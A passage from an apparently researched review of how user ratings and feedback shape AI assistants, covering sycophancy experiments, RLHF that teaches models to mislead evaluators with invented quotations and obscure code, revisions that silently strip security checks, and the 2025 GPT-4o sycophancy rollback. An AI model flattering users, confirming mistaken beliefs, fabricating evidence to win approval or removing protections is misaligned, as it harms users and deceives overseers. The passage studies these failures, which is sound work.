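The low ratings are weak evidence that people recognise bad advice once they have acted on it, because the researchers often identified the first two groups by expressions of regret. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Someone who writes this is unlikely to give a thumbs up, so the low ratings partly result from how the researchers defined the groups. A user who sent such a message and was pleased with the reply would probably not have been included.

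The users with false beliefs are more informative, because they did not have to express regret to be counted in their group. In the December sample, some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and the consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and isolation. Most still expressed belief rather than regret. A person who thinks her family is spying on her may treat the distress her accusation causes them as further proof.

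The ratings are also limited because each applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that people probably rate conversations that stand out, so the sample may contain too many very good and very bad ones. Users who regret something may also never return to the chat to mention it.

High ratings from users do not automatically carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts. This did not much change the share of disempowering responses. The reward model therefore did not favour such responses as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest, but it did not select against them much either.

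### Agreeable advice about personal conflicts

Experiments can show how a particular kind of answer affects people, which ratings from real use cannot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of these cases, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

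They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

After discussing a real conflict with the sycophantic model, participants rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the non-sycophantic model. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, where willingness to repair the relationship was 21 to 28% lower. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after non-sycophantic advice, compared with 50% after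 sycophantic advice.

Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" although it mainly repeated their own view. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement.

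These results fill a gap in Naveed and Fain's study of assistant personas, which found that users liked an objective assistant less but did not clearly show that this preference harmed them. However, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and did not follow participants to see what happened to their relationships. Some participants who discussed a real conflict may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. So the difference between the groups could come partly from the critical replies making people more willing to apologise.

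If the advice damages a friendship, the user may never find out that it was bad. When the friend stops calling, the user, now more certain of being right, can easily blame the friend. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which would have suggested a different explanation.

### A benefit that developers misjudged

People can misjudge an outcome even after experiencing it. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, yet believed it had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) recounts.

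The programmers were experts, and they knew when they had started and finished each task, but they could not observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. The buyer of the $950 dishwasher lacked the same kind of information. Random assignment gave METR a fair comparison across many tasks, which no single programmer could make from memory.

The slowdown was measured in early 2025 and may no longer hold. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) reported that the data gave an unreliable signal. More and more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who expect to gain most stay away, the experiment will probably underestimate the gain. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change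 (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents*). *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) therefore rejects claims that the new experiment established an 18% productivity gain.

Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the later data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. These figures have the same selection problem as the rest of the experiment. The 2025 trial is better evidence that people can misjudge the size, and even the direction, of AI's effect than that AI still slows them down.

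### What it takes to learn from outcomes

A consequence can correct a user's judgement only if it arrives while she can still use the information, she notices it, and she traces it to the draft. Suppose the booking site has a 90% chance of producing a double booking within three months. The physiotherapist is certain to notice two patients in her waiting room, and there is an 80% chance that she blames the site rather than her own diary. Her chance of learning about the flaw is then 0.9 × 1 × 0.8, or 72%. For the open records, suppose there is a 50% chance that a stranger reads them, a 2% chance that she hears of it if so, and a 50% chance that she then finds the cause. Her chance of learning about that flaw is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.5%. These figures are invented, but a single very small probability makes waiting for feedback almost useless.

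The fee for missed appointments is an intermediate case. She can count missed appointments, but patients who leave because of the fee may never tell her why. The count also varies by chance. If she normally has ten missed appointments a month and they occur independently, she will have seven or fewer in about 22% of months even if the fee has no effect, so one good month is weak evidence that the fee works. Writing down at the start what she expects, and by when, would at least stop her from adjusting the forecast to fit the result.

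Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose a way to collect delayed judgements during ordinary use. Their browser extension, BITE, asks for a rating after a chatbot conversation about one of nine topics, such as shopping or travel. It then watches the user's Gmail for a message that seems related, such as a hotel confirmation. When it finds one, it shows the original conversation and asks whether the user would now rate it differently. It can also ask permission to share the browsing history from the time in between, which some participants found useful for remembering how they had reached a decision.

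Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating for 40 conversations, lowering it for 32, and their accuracy rating for 23, lowering it for 20. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.045). With five qualities tested and eight participants, this is weak evidence of a general decline. The repeated questions also made at least one participant more critical of the chatbot's praise, so the study itself may have caused some of the changes.

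The participants' reasons are more useful than the averages. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy when emailing colleagues, and a colleague then explained that the policy was no longer in force. This correction met all three conditions because it came quickly, came from someone who knew the subject, and addressed one particular claim. Another participant found a recipe confusing and the meal disappointing. A third read research papers after a conversation about a school project and raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy. Two of these three learned from other sources and didn't have to wait for a good or bad result.

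BITE also shows how hard it is to detect outcomes automatically. An email counts as related to a conversation only if both are on the same topic and the words they share make up more than half of all the different words in the two texts. An email with 100 different words can never match a conversation with 400, because the share cannot exceed a quarter. A patient's complaint that "someone else had my ten o'clock slot" would share few words with a long exchange about button sizes. The extension would not have followed that exchange anyway, since coding is not among its nine topics.

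Gebreegziabher and colleagues point out that a matching email does not prove that the user acted on the advice, or that the advice caused what happened. They also cannot tell whether later ratings were more accurate or only reflected hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was predictable once it is known. Luck can also make a sensible plan fail or a poor one succeed. Two days is too short for many consequences to appear. A user may discover in that time that a recipe does not work, but not that a cancellation fee has driven patients away.

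Delayed feedback is most useful when a mistake does little harm and the user will face a similar decision again. The physiotherapist can apologise for a double booking, have the agent fix the site and test the next version for the same fault. If she learns from a newspaper that strangers have read her patients' notes, fixing the security flaw will not make the notes private again.

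## What happens to hidden qualities as a draft is revised

A round of feedback can also create a hidden flaw in a draft that was sound. Suppose the agent did give the physiotherapist's booking site an access check, so that only she and the patient concerned can open a record. In the twelfth round she types: "My receptionist gets a 'not found' page when she clicks on a patient. Please fix it." The page appears because of this line, which allows only the therapist and the patient:

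```
const allowed = record && (user.isTherapist || record.patientId === user.id)
```

A careful agent would add receptionists to the people who may open any record. A careless one might shorten the line:

```
const allowed = record
```

The receptionist can now open every record, but so can every logged-in patient. The physiotherapist approves the repair because it looks the same on her screen as one that gives access only to the receptionist.

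### How a request for one thing changes another

The check would probably have survived if her request had mentioned it, or if the agent had run a test that failed whenever a patient opened someone else's record. She didn't know the check existed, so she neither mentioned it nor supplied such a test. Whether it survived then depended on the agent working out why the line was there.

Losses like this can add up, because she can ask for repairs only to the damage she sees. She complains if a revision breaks the calendar and gets it back, but nobody asks for the check back when a revision removes it. Suppose each revision has a 3% chance of removing the check (an invented figure). The chance that it survives twenty revisions is then 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

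Models also damage content that they have no reason to change. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much of a document survives repeated editing. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitles, with pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. For example, a model had to split a ledger into files by expense type, then merge them back in date order. Done correctly, each pair restores the original document. After ten pairs, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average.

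Models left a document almost intact in some rounds and badly damaged it in a few others. Drops of at least ten points (out of 100) within a single pair of edits accounted for about 80% of the total loss. A good first revision was therefore a poor guide to later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after the first pair but ended at 48 and 64. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the best ones mostly introduced errors into it, which are probably harder to notice.

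Python code was an exception, since 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. This suggests that the booking site is at less risk of accidental damage. But the test asked models to reverse each change, whereas a user's request for simpler or faster code may lead a model to remove something permanently.

### Ten rounds of improvement

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested what such requests do to secure code. They chose ten C and Java programs for sensitive tasks such as storing passwords and validating permissions. Scanning tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in any of them. They then asked GPT-4o to revise each program ten times, starting each round from the previous result. They did this with four kinds of request, which made 40 chains and 400 revised programs. They looked for vulnerabilities after every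 round, but no one corrected the code between rounds.

| What the requests asked for | Vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Faster code or lower memory use | 124 | 37 |
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 14 |

Feature requests led to the most vulnerabilities, as expected, since each feature adds code that can contain them. Requests for efficiency led to the most critical ones. In one of those chains, the model's first revision removed the bounds checks from a memory function, which make sure that data fit into the space set aside for them. These checks take time to run and have no visible effect while the data fit, so they are an obvious cut for a model told only to make the code faster.

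Requests for better security did the least harm, but they still introduced 38 vulnerabilities into programs that started with none. The model often replaced standard encryption functions with its own versions, or added layers of protection that did not work together. About a quarter of these rounds improved security on balance, and most of those were among the first three.

The next chain began with a safe function, which sent users' values to the database separately from the command. The researchers asked the model only to improve the code.

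| Round | What the model did | Resulting weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simplified the way queries are built | It no longer kept values separate from the command |
| 4 | Built queries by joining pieces of text | Text typed by a user can become part of a command |
| 6 | Stored queries for reuse | The code checks input too little |
| 8 | Added transactions, which group several changes together | The result can depend on which of two operations finishes first |
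| 10 | Added a general layer between the program and the database | Attackers have several ways to inject commands |

In round 2 the function lost a protection. After that, the model mostly added things nobody had asked for, and each addition introduced a weakness. Shukla and colleagues note that the code generally looked more sophisticated with every round, which might reassure someone who judged it by appearance.

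Some of the paper's figures are hard to interpret, including its headline result of a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The original programs had no vulnerabilities, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined, so the comparison must start at a later round, which Shukla and colleagues do not identify.

They also report 387 "distinct" vulnerabilities without defining "distinct". The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7, and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. If "first rounds" means rounds 1 and 2, counting each vulnerability again in every round gives a total of 40 × (2 × 2.1 + 5 × 4.7 + 3 × 6.2), or about 1,850, for the 40 chains. The total of 387 makes sense only if they counted a vulnerability once, however many rounds it persisted. Each chain would then have picked up about ten vulnerabilities and still had about six at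 the end, which is plausible.

### Protections that disappear without a warning

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java programs. It also used GPT-4o and ten rounds of the same four kinds of request. In 43.7% of the 96 chains, a scanner found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start. The share was 52.8% for feature requests and 28.6% for requests to strengthen security. However, the rates for the four kinds of request average only 41%, and the paper doesn't explain why the overall figure is higher.

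A scanner looks for known patterns of bad code, so it can miss the removal of good code. Chen and colleagues give three examples in which the scanner reported nothing. When asked to simplify a program, the model deleted a function that checked what users had typed. When asked to improve performance, it replaced specific error handling with a block that silently discarded every error. When asked for an administrator shortcut, it created a path around the permission check, much as in the receptionist's case.

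Their remedy is to turn existing protections into conditions that every revision has to meet:

1. One AI agent searches the current code for protections. It looks for telling function names such as those beginning with "validate", for typical patterns such as permission errors, and for checks that stand between a user's input and a dangerous operation. It records what it finds as "anchors".
2. A second agent revises the code, with instructions to preserve the anchors.
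3. A third agent runs the program's tests, compares scanner results with those for the previous version, limits the size of the change, and confirms that the important anchors are still there. If the revision fails, the old version stays in place.
4. A fourth agent works out why a revision failed and passes the lesson on to the next attempt.

Chen and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones, using the small model GPT-5-Nano to write the revisions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, counted hidden weaknesses in the first and last versions of each program.

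| Protection during revision | Chains that ended with more hidden weaknesses |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 10.4% |
| Reject revisions that fail the tests | 22.9% |
| Reject revisions in which the scanner finds new vulnerabilities | 20.8% |
| Reject revisions on either ground | 12.5% |
| Full method | 2.1% |

The full method did much better than the others, although the counts depend on one AI reviewer's judgement. The evidence that a scanner alone makes matters worse is less clear. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a clean scan as proof of safety and then attempt larger rewrites, but the model changed about as many lines of code with the scanner as without it. If each method ran on 96 chains, the two rates amount to 20 chains and 12, and chance could produce that difference.

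With the full method, the agents completed 77% of the requested revisions, compared with 100% without any safeguard. The physiotherapist would see some of her requests fail and might well prefer an agent without the safeguard. The method also protects only what the agent has already written. It could have saved the access check in the receptionist's case, but it can't supply a check that was never there.

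### Newer models and real projects

Chen and colleagues also ran 96 chains with each of three models newer than GPT-4o. The scanner found more critical and high-severity vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 10.5% of chains with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's 43.7% also includes minor vulnerabilities, so comparing it with these rates does not show how much the newer models improved. A limited search found no repeat of either experiment with models released in 2026.

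The closest recent evidence concerns the general quality of code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 coding agents, including ones running GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on programs built in stages. At each stage, the agent had to extend its own earlier code to meet new requirements, without any record of the previous conversation. Someone who opens a new chat for every change puts her agent in much the same position, because it has to infer from the code alone why each line is there.

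In 77% of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. In one program written by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. That share also rose in 53% of 473 software projects on GitHub, so code written by people deteriorates too, though less often and more slowly. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from start to finish, and a user who can't read code may notice only that changes are becoming more expensive.

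Error handling deteriorated more than ordinary functions. At the first stage, the programs passed 80.1% of the tests on how they responded to failures, and at the last stage 62.2%. For the detailed tests of normal behaviour, the share fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%. The later tests may have been harder. Basic functions also got worse, as the share of stages at which a program passed every core test fell from 64.6% to 35.5%.

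Orlanski and colleagues also told three of the agents to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code. The programs started out cleaner, but those from two of the three still got worse from stage to stage. A general instruction at the start can therefore improve the first draft without preventing later revisions from making it worse.

No person reacted to the drafts in any of these experiments, so nobody knows how large the effect is when a user gives feedback in the ordinary way. A real user might stop after three rounds or happen to notice a problem. She might also cause harm that the automated requests did not, such as by asking the agent to remove a login page. The security chains repeated one kind of request ten times, which pushes a model to keep changing code that no longer needs changes, whereas people usually ask for different things.

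Revision does remove protections in real projects, but in the audit by Deng and colleagues, only about 8% of the flaws came from weakening a protection to clear a visible error. Far more came from breaking unstated rules. Protections that agents never add may therefore be a larger problem than protections they later remove, although the 8% covers only one way of losing them.

### What users say about a draft

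How much else a revision changes depends partly on how precisely the user describes the problem. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) examined repeated attempts to repair insecure code, with tests after each attempt. Further attempts often helped when the flaw report gave an exact location and the model changed only that part. When the report was vague, the changes tended to spread across several files, and the model used later attempts to undo the side effects.

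Users' critiques are often vague. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which only about 4% contained any feedback, often as brief as "wrong". (Anthropic's much higher figure counts any kind of refinement and covers only multi-turn conversations.) They interviewed 16 people about how they respond when a chatbot gets something wrong. Participants typically asked it to improve the flow or fix the vocabulary. Many repeated their prompt, started a new chat, or accepted a mediocre answer and corrected it themselves. One said, "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it."

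Several participants had seen a revision go further than they wanted. One complained that the system did more than asked, "messing up other parts of my code". Another hesitated to give feedback without specifying the exact files, for fear of the same thing. These participants could tell that something had broken. Participants also said they checked output only roughly, which one called "more of a gut check".

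In a second study, 20 people each wrote two texts, such as a fellowship application, with AI help. They used ordinary ChatGPT for one text and a version with extra tools for the other. This version let them attach comments to particular passages and could ask them questions when their feedback was unclear.

| Feedback messages that | With ChatGPT | With the extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
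| Said what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Were clearly worded | 78% | 85% |

The first two improvements were statistically significant, and the messages more than doubled in length. People can therefore give much better feedback when the software makes it easier. It is unclear whether the texts also improved, because participants rated the results about equally and Sharma and colleagues had no one else judge them.

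The writing tasks also drew on participants' own experience, so they had the knowledge they needed to judge the drafts. Even so, they didn't mention what the text was for in two-thirds of their messages to ordinary ChatGPT. Users are even less likely to restate a requirement they have never heard of, such as a security rule.

### When the critique contains a mistake

A precise critique can also be wrong. Suppose the physiotherapist finds two patients booked for ten o'clock and tells the agent, "People are clicking the button twice. Please switch it off after the first click." The agent makes the change, and she sees the button go grey after a click. But the double booking came from two patients on different devices, so the fault is still there. The agent would have helped her more by questioning her explanation.

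*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) studied this problem with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to improve two faulty prediction models, with 10 to 15 minutes of chatbot help for each. The study used two chatbots, both running GPT-4.1. One was instructed to support the student's beliefs, right or wrong. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected mistakes.

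Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not significantly different from no improvement. They put mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar extent. The results differed because the sycophantic chatbot confirmed the mistakes and the students then acted on them.

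One student asked about a problem the program did not have, and the chatbot supplied irrelevant code to solve it. The student took the code as a sign of being on the right track and said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot." The student spent several more turns trying to get the code to run, but the chatbot's feedback only made the wrong solution more elaborate.

The students also rated how sure they were of 12 statements about each task, before and after using the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot made them less confident in their wrong beliefs, while the sycophantic one had no significant effect on that confidence. The number of beliefs they got right did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so the corrections mainly changed how sure the students were. One student, however, dismissed an accurate warning and later rated the chatbot unreliable because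 of it.

Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other. They rated the two as similarly helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and some blamed their own questions for the poorer results. A developer relying on their ratings would have had little reason to prefer the chatbot that helped them more.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much ordinary assistants differ. Bo and colleagues made one chatbot sycophantic on purpose. A separate model with access to the solutions also identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. An ordinary assistant doesn't get this information, so it may fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't recognise it.

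The researchers also asked students to write down their own theories first and encouraged them to start from those theories. In pilot sessions, open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" had revealed little of what a student believed, and the two chatbots had behaved alike. This suggests that a user who is unsure of the cause of a problem could describe the problem before offering a theory. The physiotherapist, for example, could report that two patients had the same appointment and ask how that might have happened before she mentions the button.

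## What happens when models are trained on approval

In the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues, students rated a chatbot that confirmed their mistakes about as highly as one that corrected them. Training an assistant on ratings like these affects everyone who uses it later.

### From ratings to habits

Suppose an assistant writes two privacy notices for the physiotherapist. One states an exact number of years for keeping patients' notes, and the other tells her to look the period up. She prefers the first. The developer collects many such comparisons and trains a reward model on them. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers draft A to draft B is

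1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the raters' choices as well as possible. If raters prefer the exact number in 60% of comparisons between otherwise equal notices, the number adds about 0.405 to a notice's score.

The developer then trains the assistant to write drafts that score highly, with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from its original behaviour. At the best trade-off between score and penalty, training multiplies the odds that a notice contains an exact number by e^(0.405/β). If the assistant used to give an exact number in 10% of notices, it will now give one in about 86% if β is 0.1, or 46% if β is 0.2.

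These figures are invented, and real training only approximates the best trade-off. But the example shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant, even though four in ten raters preferred the other notice.

If raters can't tell whether the number of years is right, a wrong number adds as much to the score as a right one. A reward model might still learn to favour accuracy from questions that raters can judge, and then favour it on questions they can't. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

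### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known right answers, so it could compare what people approved with what was correct.

In the reading task, QuALITY, a small model (Llama-2-7B) answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models.

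In the programming task, APPS, another small model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average. In a pilot study, people checking such programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests. This stand-in for human approval correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

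People then judged the output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more money for correct judgments.

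| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases, and it fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena preferences. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions cannot explain the rise. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness cannot explain it either. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors after training, but the average increase was only just statistically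 significant (p = 0.049) because the group was so small.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of on approval. Accuracy rose, and false approvals increased much less than they had with approval training. In the reading task, however, the models' explanations were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, so approval rose little or not at all despite the gain in accuracy.

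### What the trained models wrote

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. One question asked what redirecting money to open-access journals would do. The trained model supported the wrong answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of figures on how much national economies would gain. An evaluator agreed because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

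Training also made the arguments more consistent. In one case, the untrained model defended one answer at length and then switched to the other, which alerted the evaluator. The trained model argued for the wrong answer throughout and convinced its evaluator.

The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all the tests evaluators came up with, usually three to five. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the evaluator rejected it because its error was easy to find in a short, separate function. The trained model's program used nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow. On average, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past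 the end of a list.

Rewarding a program for passing two simple tests is a reasonable imitation of the physiotherapist clicking through her booking site.

### A reading test without the reading

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted in December 2025, that much of that paper's result may come from errors in the set-up. They had planned to build on the work, but noticed that their own trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

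They traced part of the problem to the training code, which cut each story to its first 482 tokens, although the model could process about 4,000. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories as no longer containing enough information to settle the question.

The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the story, so they could not check a quotation or a claim against the text. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither problem, though a table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs, and the story is not among them.

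The reading model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not reliably reward it for doing so. Training could still make the argument sound better. Accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing on questions with two possible answers.

The critics repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena type of reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and marked which quotations came from the story. Accuracy then rose from about 49% to 72%.

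The critics also ran the test with the stories cut again, keeping the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward model's scores rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the full stories. Either the newer model or the changed prompts removed the small decline, but the critics did not test which.

The human study was not repeated, so nobody knows how often people would approve the corrected model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. The reading model that had learned from judgements of arguments was not retested either, though its reward model had also not been given the story.

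The programming result is less affected, although the critics did not rerun that training either. The code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on evaluators.

### Was the missing information a mistake?

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward signal were intentional. They wanted to see what happens when supervision is poor, and they never instructed the models to deceive or directly rewarded deception. They argued that a person with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article is a realistic stand-in. They added that shortening the text is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power of the largest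 laboratories.

The critics had already answered part of this. The judgements of arguments came from earlier research in which the judges had not read the whole story either. But those judges had other help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that checked whether a quotation was real.

The reply is more convincing about the judge than about the model being trained. Many raters, like the physiotherapist, can't check the answers they are rating. But a coding agent usually has what it needs to write an access check, whereas the reading model usually lacked the passage that contained the answer. A model that can do the task properly may gain more approval by improving its work than its presentation, as happened in the critics' rerun.

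The dispute is also about how to describe the experiment. The paper presents it as a standard training set-up in which misleading behaviour appeared without anyone intending it. In their reply, the authors call it a "model organism", a system researchers build to study a problem under controlled conditions. Under that description, the reading experiment is evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has enough information, but poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people.

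### An update that users liked

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a more realistic but less controlled example. The company released the update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model also endorsed harmful and delusional statements. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

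OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

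Before the release, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like it. The automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off". They were more worried about its tone and style, and had not explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

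The testers' doubts were more informative than the ratings, even though the testers had not identified the fault precisely. This may be because they spent a long time with the model and knew what behaviour the company wanted, while a user rating a single answer knew only whether they liked it. Positive ratings from the trial could not have ruled out sycophancy, because a sycophantic model is likely to receive them.

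It is less clear how much the new rating signal contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI did not report a version trained without the thumbs data, which would have isolated the signal's effect. Research on sycophancy often has the same weakness. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the evidence that training on preferences strengthens sycophancy is mostly observational and often cannot separate the effect of the reward signal from that of the training method.

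OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the ratings look good. In its first statement, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change resembles the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues tested.

The company recognised the problem within days, partly through user feedback, because the flattery was visible in a very large number of conversations. Users would not have reported a flaw they could not see.

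### When better answers carry something extra

Training on ratings can go wrong even when the raters can see everything that matters. A rater who picks the better of two answers doesn't give a reason, so training can also reinforce anything that tends to accompany good answers.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) with a model they had trained to respond in two ways to requests containing the words "can you". About half the time it wrote a good answer that mentioned AI, relevant or not, and the rest of the time it wrote a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers used the best and worst answers to each request as training data.

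In 41% of these pairs, only the better answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1%, only the worse one did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance (36% and 1%). After further training on the comparisons, the share of the model's answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. Picking whichever of 16 answers had the highest reward score, without further training the model, raised the share from 20% to 60%.

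When GPT-4.1 compared answers that differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI, it preferred the answer without the word 79% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings preferred the answer with the word 77% of the time. Training reversed the preference because the rankings recorded only which answer was better.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection test with nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla or Coca-Cola, claims that one sex is superior, and a tendency towards self-preservation. All nine became more common. Reward models from other developers, which had no bias towards the word "AI", also selected more answers that contained it, because they correctly scored the better answers higher and those answers happened to mention AI.

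A written critique could have exposed the problem, since a user can say, "This is good, but why does it keep mentioning AI?" But users can only point out a bias they can notice.

The effect depends on how the bias relates to answer quality. When the biased answers were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the share did not rise. Training on the skewed comparisons also increased mentions of AI in two models without the built-in habit, from 10% to 21% of answers in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. These increases were far smaller than in the model built to show the effect.

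Existing remedies reduced the bias but also limited gains in quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held the bias to 59% and 67% of answers, but the resulting models beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third design, the resulting model won more than 90% of comparisons, while the bias reached 100% of answers. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality then improved more slowly.

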